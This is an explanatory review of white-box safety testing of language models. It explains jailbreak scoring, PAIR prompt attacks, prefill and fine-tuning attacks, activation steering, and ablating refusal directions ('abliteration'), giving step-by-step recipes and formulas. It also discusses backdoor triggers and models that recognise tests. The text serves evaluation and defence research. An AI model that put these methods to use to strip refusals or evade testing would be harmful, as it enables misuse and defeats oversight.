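# Should pre-deployment safety evaluations include white-box attacks on model internals?

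## What is a white-box attack on a language model?

A white-box attack on a language model uses access to the model's internals (its weights, activations or gradients) to try to make the model do what its developer trained it not to do. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user would. Both can form part of pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted that outside audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough.

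Who can carry out a white-box attack after release depends largely on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with the developer and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The beginning of a reply therefore becomes part of the model's input for the rest, and several attacks exploit this.

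The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, so they differ from one input to the next.

The computation runs through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each layer reads from the vector, does its own calculation and adds the result back in. That result stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. Someone who adds their own vector partway up the stack can therefore influence every layer above that point, which is how activation steering works.

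A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the model's calculation. Each slope is how fast a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing to help, would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to nudge all the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error on a batch of examples, and each nudge is called a gradient step. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can also take gradients with respect to the input to find changes to a prompt that are likely to help the attack.

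### Suppression and removal

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning to try to remove specific knowledge from it. Either method can leave the model with a capability it no longer shows.

For refusal training, the evidence is fairly direct. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base version of the model, which had no refusal training. Forcing its replies to begin with a refusal phrase was enough to cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

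This makes an easy shortcut available in training, and the chat model seems to have learned it. When Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with the base model token by token along harmful answers, their probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, where the chat model would continue much as the base model would. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Six steps are very few for teaching a model a range of harmful subjects, so the fine-tuning more likely removed a shallow safeguard against things the model could already do.

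Safety training can affect more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, measured 20 to 100 tokens into a reply. This makes the model harder to attack through the opening of its reply, but it does not show that the training removed the harmful knowledge.

Unlearning has a more ambitious goal. By the usual criterion, stated in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), it succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning that the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts while the knowledge may persist in the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations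 of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods and found that 16 or fewer gradient steps could undo every one that had left the model generally useful.

Experiments on very small networks suggest that when erased knowledge returns after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has not always retaught it. If it had, the return would not be evidence about whether the knowledge was ever gone. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a logical clause from a network and then trained the network on unrelated clauses. The erased clause could still return, and the weights tended to move along the same line that the erasure had followed, which random drift would not explain well. Large models may behave differently.

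Unlearning can also be partial. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a path from the original weights to the unlearned ones along which a model first stops reciting the target text and later loses the underlying knowledge. An unlearning run that stopped between those two points would pass a test of recitation even though the model still had the knowledge.

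*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), another toy-model study, points out that raising a suppressed output proves little by itself in a recovery test. The recovered model must also distinguish inputs that contain the feature from inputs that lack it.

### Access, and what the attack changes

People often use "white-box" to describe either the access a tester has or the part of the system that the attack alters. A gradient-optimised prompt is white-box only in the first sense, because the tester needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradients but changes only the prompt.

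The best-known method comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. An algorithm uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens at each position, tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. This search requires white-box access, but it produces text that anyone can paste into a chat window. The text may also work on models other than the one used to compute the gradients, which is why Casper and colleagues list transferred attacks among the techniques available to testers with only black-box access.

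*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, divides white-box attacks into those that modify the model and those that use its internal signals to craft an input. Che and colleagues classify attacks by what they change. An input-space attack changes only the prompt, even if the attacker used model internals to find it. A model tampering attack changes the activations or the weights. The table classifies six common attacks both ways.

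| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreak | Prompts and replies only | The prompt |
| Gradient-optimised prompt | Gradients during the search, prompts only afterwards | The prompt |
| Pre-written answer opening | Control over the first tokens of the reply | The start of the reply |
| Activation steering | Activations while the model runs | The activations |
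| Weight editing | The weights | Chosen weights, without further training |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | The weights, through further training |

A prefill, or pre-written opening to the model's answer, fits neither of Che and colleagues' categories well. The attacker leaves the prompt alone and writes the first words of the answer, so the model continues as if it had already agreed. *INSEP* (2026) notes that the attacker edits no weights and estimates no direction in the activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can use a prefill, and some developers' interfaces have offered it as a feature. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models and got harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95%.

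Fine-tuning also blurs the access column, because some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API without seeing its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way.

### How testers score an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack. Testers usually allow several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. This makes the number of attempts part of the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic for independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

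chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

When *p* is 1%, the same attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that applied stricter criteria. Of 50 final answers they checked from one of the models, 31 were translations of the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

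The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge, itself a language model, decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes:

StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Vague or incoherent compliance scores close to 0, which is appropriate because it is of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the 0 to 1 scale, matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while their own judge overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching overstated success partly because jailbreaks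 tend to make models less capable. The same caution applies to tampering, because careless changes to a model's internals can make it incoherent as well as stop it refusing.

Tests of unlearning need to measure a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to answer. They usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a full set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 questions in the public dataset. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous material but not itself dangerous. Random guessing gets about 25% right.

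Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They say a high score does not make a model unsafe, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan. Their reading of low scores seems sound for a model that never learned the subject, but it is much less reliable for one that has been through unlearning. Che and colleagues started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. Unlearning with a method from Li's group lowered its score to 26%, barely above guessing. The best prompt attack raised the unlearned model's score to 34%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 57%.

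### Two reasons to attack the internals

There are two separate reasons for white-box testing, and they answer to different threat models. (A threat model states who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want.)

One purpose of a white-box attack is to measure the threat from attackers who will have the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the cost can be small. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a case in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that an attacker can also get past safeguards without further training, by editing activations or weights. In these cases, the white-box test uses the same methods a real attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore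 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model requires analysis of its harms under malicious fine-tuning. Che and colleagues extend this reasoning to models whose weights may leak and to those with fine-tuning APIs.

The other reason concerns models that users can only prompt. Testers attack the internals of such a model to estimate weaknesses they have not found, because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They are not simulating a real attack, since nobody outside the developer will steer the model's activations. Che and colleagues borrow this idea from safety engineering, where a building has to bear several times the load it is expected to carry. A model that holds up when testers push on its internals might also hold up against prompts that nobody has written yet.

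This second argument, unlike the first, assumes that tampering and prompting exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues caution that the mechanisms may be less alike than the argument requires. Suppose a short fine-tuning run removes the refusals from two models, one about to be released for download and the other available only through an API that doesn't offer fine-tuning. Any user of the downloadable model will be able to do what the testers did. For the API model, the testers have learned that the capability exists, but they still have to work out whether a prompt could elicit it.

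## What can testing with prompts alone show, and what can it miss?

Testers can check directly whether a prompt can get a harmful answer from a closed model by trying prompts. For a black-box jailbreak test, they choose a set of harmful requests, an attack that rewrites them, a maximum number of tries, and a judge that decides which answers count as harmful.

### A test from start to finish

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model does the rewriting. For each harmful request, it works as follows:

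1. The attacking model writes a prompt that disguises the request, for example as role-play.
2. The target model answers the prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it is not, the attacking model sees the failed prompt and the answer, and writes a new prompt.

For each of 100 requests, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations, each with up to three rounds, so the target answered at most 90 prompts per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, on 48% against GPT-4 and on none against Claude 2.1. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

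The rates also depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but the team chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, largely because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the answers that were not jailbreaks. Llama Guard also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors change the result when each request gets one answer:

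reported rate = (share of real jailbreaks caught × true rate) + (share of other answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the true attack success rate were 50%, a judge with Llama Guard's error rates would measure 30%, and one with GPT-4's would measure about 55%. The zero success rate for Claude 2.1 therefore means PAIR found nothing this judge could detect in 90 tries per request.

### What prompt tests do well

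Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as a kind of existence proof. A harmful answer shows that the failure is possible. If the model is closed, the answer also shows that the failure can happen under realistic conditions, because any user could have sent the same prompt. Most of the jailbreaks that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) catalogue in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* only require an attacker to send inputs and read outputs.

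Black-box tests can also cover the whole product. Many products filter the prompt before it reaches the model, the model's answer, or both. A tester who uses the ordinary interface must get past these filters, as an attacker would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and the queries are easy to repeat.

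Casper and colleagues point out that a tester working with prompts alone cannot study a system's filters separately from its model. If a filter blocks every harmful request, the tester learns little about the model behind it. This matters if the developer later loosens the filter or offers the model without it.

Prompt tests can closely resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers give a new model the openings of past conversations, stripped of identifying details, and have it write the next reply. They can then forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur and check the forecast after release. The method is harder to apply when the model uses outside tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the state those tools were in. Because it relies on past conversations, it is also better suited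 to estimating everyday failures than to anticipating new attacks.

### The lower-bound argument

The worst behaviour that testers find with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst that any prompt could produce, because a prompt they didn't try may elicit something worse. Che and colleagues base their case for tampering attacks partly on this limit.

Any set of test prompts leaves almost all possible prompts untried. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^20, or roughly 10^102, different strings of 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

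The task is less hopeless than this count suggests, because neither testers nor attackers search blindly. PAIR uses each refusal to refine its next prompt, and its successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average. Most 20-token strings are also gibberish, but testers cannot ignore gibberish altogether because gradient-based attacks often produce suffixes that look like it.

*Conflux* (2026) gives a short proof of the same point without counting prompts. Suppose two safeguards respond identically to every input in a test, but one fails on an input the test doesn't include. The test must give both the same verdict, so it cannot establish that either is safe on every input. An evaluator could rule out such a failure by assuming something about how the safeguard behaves on untested inputs, but the verdict would then depend on that assumption.

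White-box attacks also have this problem. A tester who fails to restore a capability in ten fine-tuning runs has not ruled out that an eleventh would succeed. So the case for adding white-box attacks needs more than the lower-bound argument. It also needs evidence that they find failures that prompt testing misses, or find failures with less effort.

The argument also assumes that the judge labels answers correctly. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the measured success rate can be higher than the true rate, and then it isn't a lower bound.

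### What a clean result is worth

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If a prompt works 1% of the time, testers who make 100 independent tries still have about a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

That calculation simplifies by giving every request the same chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the chance varies widely between requests. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each request, about 43% would be expected to have succeeded at least once, instead of 63%. Testers who extrapolate from the average would overstate the effect of repetition and miss that some requests are much riskier than others.

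If *n* randomly chosen tests all pass, a statistical rule of thumb is that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for small *p*, where *p* is the failure rate. If a thousand tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with the same confidence.

Finding no failures in prompt testing is weak assurance for a widely used product, because the tests can miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures daily. Testers would need about three million random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

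The 3/*n* limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and an attacker does not draw prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion works and someone finds it and posts it online, its rarity no longer protects anyone. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, that a failure probability has meaning only relative to a particular distribution of prompts. Automated attacks favour prompts that are likely to succeed, so they are good at finding failures but do not measure how common those failures are.

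Two methods get more out of a limited number of queries:

- Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts.
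- Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those that produced the most severe behaviour, generate variations of them and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the final, rare outcome. If each stage kept the worst tenth, four stages would reach outcomes with a probability of one in 10,000.

The methods of Jones and colleagues and of Eshra and colleagues improve on counting failures, but neither covers an attacker who adapts. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and their misuse tests involve attackers who do not learn from refusals. Eshra and colleagues tested for very long and repetitive answers, which are costly for the operator. They describe their probabilities as reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

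Prompt testing does worst when a model behaves well unless a hidden trigger is present. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a bound on how accurately testers can estimate the risk in such cases. Suppose a trigger always causes harm and appears in half of real use but in only one test prompt in a million. With 100,000 random test prompts, the bound implies that every method of estimating the risk has an expected error of at least 11 percentage points in the worst case. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is also possible to build a trigger that no efficient tester could detect without the secret key, even by choosing each prompt based on earlier responses.

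These theorems show what is possible, but not how often real models contain such triggers. Ordinary jailbreak weaknesses are probably much easier to find, since PAIR and similar attacks do find them. A model that recognises when it is being tested would be closer to Srivastava's case. Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough for testers with access to the model's internals to estimate the risk to a chosen accuracy. That result assumes the testers already have a tool that detects the trigger inside the model better than chance. The framework also lets them sample real deployment data, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of access to the internals.

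### How far the scoring can move the result

The gap between judges on translated requests, described earlier, comes from a larger comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, and used three judges. The first checked only for refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria. The table gives the average over the three models for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests.

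| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Testers cannot correct for this by assuming that one judge is consistently stricter, because the trained classifier scored translation much higher than the third judge did and the fictional story much lower.

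The number and arrangement of tries also affected the scores. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% under the StrongREJECT criteria, and the fictional story scored 32%. The rewriting attack had five starting points, with up to five revisions from each, while the story had one try. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack to one starting point and gave the story five tries, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. The experiment changed both the number of tries and the structure of the search, so it does not show which caused the reversal.

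Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's apparent success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any disguise. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and 50% got at least one that passed the StrongREJECT criteria, or about 42% in an informal manual check. In the main test, with one try each, none of the same requests had succeeded against Llama 2 under either the refusal-phrase check or StrongREJECT. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per request at a setting that makes the model's wording unusually random. Plain repetition succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that another team had reported for its best jailbreak on the same model, although the two teams used different judges.

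The study by Nguyen and colleagues covers only three models of modest size. The team did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody has checked the third judge against human labels in this setting, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current products. Still, the reversals are large enough to be a good reason not to compare two models, or a prompt attack with a tampering attack, unless the tests used the same requests, judge and number of tries. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test prompts can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

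### The safety-margin analogy

Che and colleagues draw an analogy with buildings, which must bear several times their expected load. This is a good argument for testing beyond expected use when failure would be serious and testers know their list of attacks is incomplete. The argument isn't really needed for open-weight models, since attackers will have the weights and tampering is to be expected.

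The analogy with load-testing a beam is weaker as a guide to what a pass means. A beam that holds three tonnes will normally hold one, because loads of the same kind lie on one scale, but tampering and prompting have no common scale. Someone with the weights can also write prompts, so their best possible attack must be at least as strong as the best possible prompt. But testers run particular attacks, and a model might withstand one fine-tuning run and still comply with a cleverly worded harmful request. The analogy therefore depends on evidence that the two kinds of attack succeed against the same models, and Che and colleagues report a correlation for some tampering attacks.

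Failures are also hard to interpret. Engineers can judge a beam's safety margin by comparing the load that breaks it with the load it is expected to carry, but if a model's safeguards break after 16 gradient steps, testers can't convert those steps into an equivalent amount of prompting. They therefore have no obvious threshold for passing or failing a closed model. Fine-tuning can also change what they are measuring, because a long enough run may teach the model something new.

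Attackers also differ from most physical loads because they look for the weakest point and share what they find. This is a reason to want a larger margin. It is also a reason to test in several ways, because resistance to one kind of attack may not protect against another.

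## How do attacks on a model's activations work as tests?

An attack on activations doesn't change the model's weights, so testers don't need a training run and can turn the attack off afterwards. This often makes it the quickest kind of tampering to try. The simplest version is activation steering.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Testers who want to make a model refuse more or less often can steer it as follows:

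1. They collect two sets of prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.
2. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at or near the last token before the reply.
3. They average the activations for each set and subtract: *v* = mean(refused) − mean(answered).
4. While the model processes a new prompt, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations: *h′* = *h* + λ*v*.

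A positive λ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative λ pushes it away. Averaging over each set of prompts cancels much of the variation between individual prompts and keeps the difference between the two sets. The sets can be small. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts in each. Testers can use the same method for other contrasts, such as prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use.

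Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Testers first rescale *v* to length 1 and call the result *r*. The dot product *r*·*h* measures how far the activation *h* extends along *r*, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

*h′* = *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones have thousands. Suppose refused prompts average (3, 3) and answered prompts average (1, 1). Then *v* is (2, 2), and *r* is (1, 1)/√2. For the activation (3, 1), *r*·*h* is 4/√2, so the component along *r* is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which has no component along *r*.

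Steering with λ = −1 would also turn (3, 1) into (1, −1), because it subtracts the same (2, 2). But if the activation is already (1, −1), ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering moves it to (−1, −3). The amount ablation subtracts varies with the prompt, so there is no strength to choose, but it can only reduce the component to zero. Steering can push the component past zero, and it can also induce refusals.

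*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as ablating a direction at every layer but adding or subtracting it at only one. If the direction were ablated at a single layer, later layers could write the component back.

### The refusal direction

The best-known use of these methods is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that largely governed refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Hobbyists adopted the method under the name "abliteration", so it is a realistic attack on open-weight models as well as a test.

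The method still works on later models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then checked them by adding the direction on questions the models had answered and removing it on questions they had refused. These checks are useful because activations along a direction could differ between refused and answered prompts without that direction controlling refusal.

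Later research found more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, that the model cannot carry out, or that are too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding almost any of them still made the models refuse nearly everything, although the wording of the refusals changed.

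Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from a general set of safety refusals, only 2% to 14% of the refusals in a common test pool disappeared, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated about 70% to 87%. A tester who uses a narrow set of contrast prompts could therefore compute a poor direction, get a low success rate, and wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

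Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, show how large this error can be. They summarised the activations of harmful prompts with 16 representative points instead of one average, which gave them 16 related directions. They then searched for the combination of two to seven that best suppressed refusal when removed together. On 159 harmful requests, the attack success rates were:

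| Model | One direction removed | Several directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B with a representation-level defence | 5% | 26% |

The figures in the second column are somewhat inflated, because Piras and colleagues report the result for the best number of directions for each model. Most of the gaps are still too large for that to explain. Results also depend on implementation. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for one direction on Llama 2 7B.

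Piras and colleagues also ran prompt attacks on the same models, and neither kind of attack was stronger on every model. On Llama 3 8B, a prompt attack that searches for a suffix by making random changes succeeded 91% of the time, so a test that only removed one direction would have badly understated the model's weakness. On the defended Mistral model, the same prompt attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, while removing several directions reached 26%.

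A refusal direction also may not capture whether a model recognises a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal without removing the harmfulness signal from the activations. Successfully ablating the refusal direction may therefore leave that signal intact, and a monitor that reads activations might still be able to use it.

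### Optimised disturbances

Embedding-space and latent-space attacks use gradients to search for a disturbance that produces the output the attacker wants, rather than computing a direction from averages.

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A prompt attack can only choose among the embeddings of real tokens, but an embedding-space attack can shift them to any values, including values that no token has. A latent-space attack does the same to activations deeper in the model. In a typical version, the attacker picks a target answer and looks for a disturbance δ that makes it as likely as possible:

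minimise −log P(target answer | prompt, δ), with the length of δ at most ε

The attacker computes the gradient with respect to δ, takes a small step, shrinks δ if it exceeds the limit ε, and repeats. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of trying different token swaps.

The extra freedom makes the results harder to interpret. With a large ε, the search may make the model produce a target phrase regardless of what it knows, so a forced agreement to help is poor evidence of a dangerous capability. Testers need to limit the disturbance and judge the text that follows the target phrase. They also cannot assume that a prompt exists that would produce the same activations.

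Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients in a more restricted way, to find one direction that works across many prompts. They rewarded a direction if removing it made the model answer harmful requests but behave normally on harmless ones, and if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. On average, attacks that subtracted this direction succeeded more often than attacks that subtracted one computed from averages. For ablation, the two directions were about equally effective.

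Wollschläger and colleagues also found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction they sampled affected refusal to some degree. Two directions at right angles could still interfere, because removing one changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They therefore searched for directions that left each other's expression nearly unchanged at every layer. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the single direction computed from averages. They could also weaken one of these directions by adding an optimised suffix to the prompt, so prompt attacks can produce at least some of these internal changes.

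This makes it hard to certify a model by removing a known refusal direction and checking that it still refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues say they cannot rule out further regions they have not found.

### Choosing the strength

If the push is too weak, the model still refuses, and if it is too strong, the model produces gibberish. In between, there may be a range of strengths at which it answers harmful requests coherently. This range varies between models, and so does the effect of a given strength. When Joad and colleagues steered models towards refusal, they used a strength of 2.5 for Llama 3 8B and 100 for Gemma 2 9B, so the raw number cannot be used to compare robustness across models.

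Disturbances that are too strong can severely damage a model's output. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared random disturbances that were rescaled to suit the model's activations with ones that were not. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average perplexity was about 890 for the original answers, 700 with rescaled disturbances and 620,000 without rescaling. In one example without rescaling, the model repeated a few unrelated words. Rescaling made little difference on two Qwen models.

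As with jailbreaks, a judge that only checks for refusal phrases will count gibberish as a success. A stricter judge avoids that error, but testers may then conclude that the model lacks the capability when in fact the attack broke the model. To tell these cases apart, testers need to try several attack strengths and score each answer for usefulness as well as compliance.

Testers also need to run the altered model on ordinary tasks, because mild damage is easy to miss in fluent text. Removing the refusal direction usually has little effect on general benchmarks, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 when they removed a direction computed from averages, and to 51.4 when they removed their optimised direction. A tester who wants to know how much help a model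 could give an attacker should prefer the method that does less damage, if it suppresses refusals at least as well.

### The Activation Steering Attack

Gu and colleagues built a general test around random disturbances, which they call the Activation Steering Attack. It needs no contrasting prompts and no prior idea of where refusal sits. They draw a list of random numbers δ and rescale it so that its mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of the activation *h*:

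δ′ = μ(*h*) + σ(*h*) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

They then add δ′ to the activation at one layer while the model writes its answer, and repeat the attack separately at every layer.

Gu and colleagues track how the disturbance changes the model's likelihood of giving its original safe answer. They use the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log *P* over the tokens of that answer. If a model gives each of three tokens a probability of 0.9, the total is about 0.3. If a disturbance lowers each probability to 0.5, the total rises to about 2.1. The disturbances consistently raised the negative log-likelihood across the four models for which they plot it.

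This probe doesn't require anyone to write a harmful target answer, and it gives a continuous reading even when the model still refuses. It is limited as a safety measure because a safe answer also becomes less likely when the model switches to a different refusal or to gibberish. Gu and colleagues therefore used a second language model to judge whether the new answers were harmful.

They tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests. With one attack per layer, this produced 43,200 answers. The table gives the results for the five safety-trained chat models in the main comparison.

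| Model | Success with no attack | Success at the best single layer | Success at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |

Safety training made much less difference under attack. Before the attack, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 46% of requests and the safety-trained version to 12%. Under attack at one or more layers, the figures rose to 96% and 94%. Gu and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour alone may overestimate how robust a model's safety is.

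The last column needs some caution because it counts a request as a success if any layer works. The attack therefore gets 28 tries on the smallest model in the table and 80 on the largest, and the judge gets as many chances to make a mistake. In a check against human labels on 100 answers, the judge was right 79% of the time, but Gu and colleagues do not say how many of its errors were false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of safe answers, independently at each layer, a model with 32 layers would appear to fail on about 48% of requests without one real success. This problem affects the figures for the best single layer less.

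Those figures also vary with the random draw. Across three draws, the best-layer success rate on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65%, so one draw isn't enough to compare models whose scores are close.

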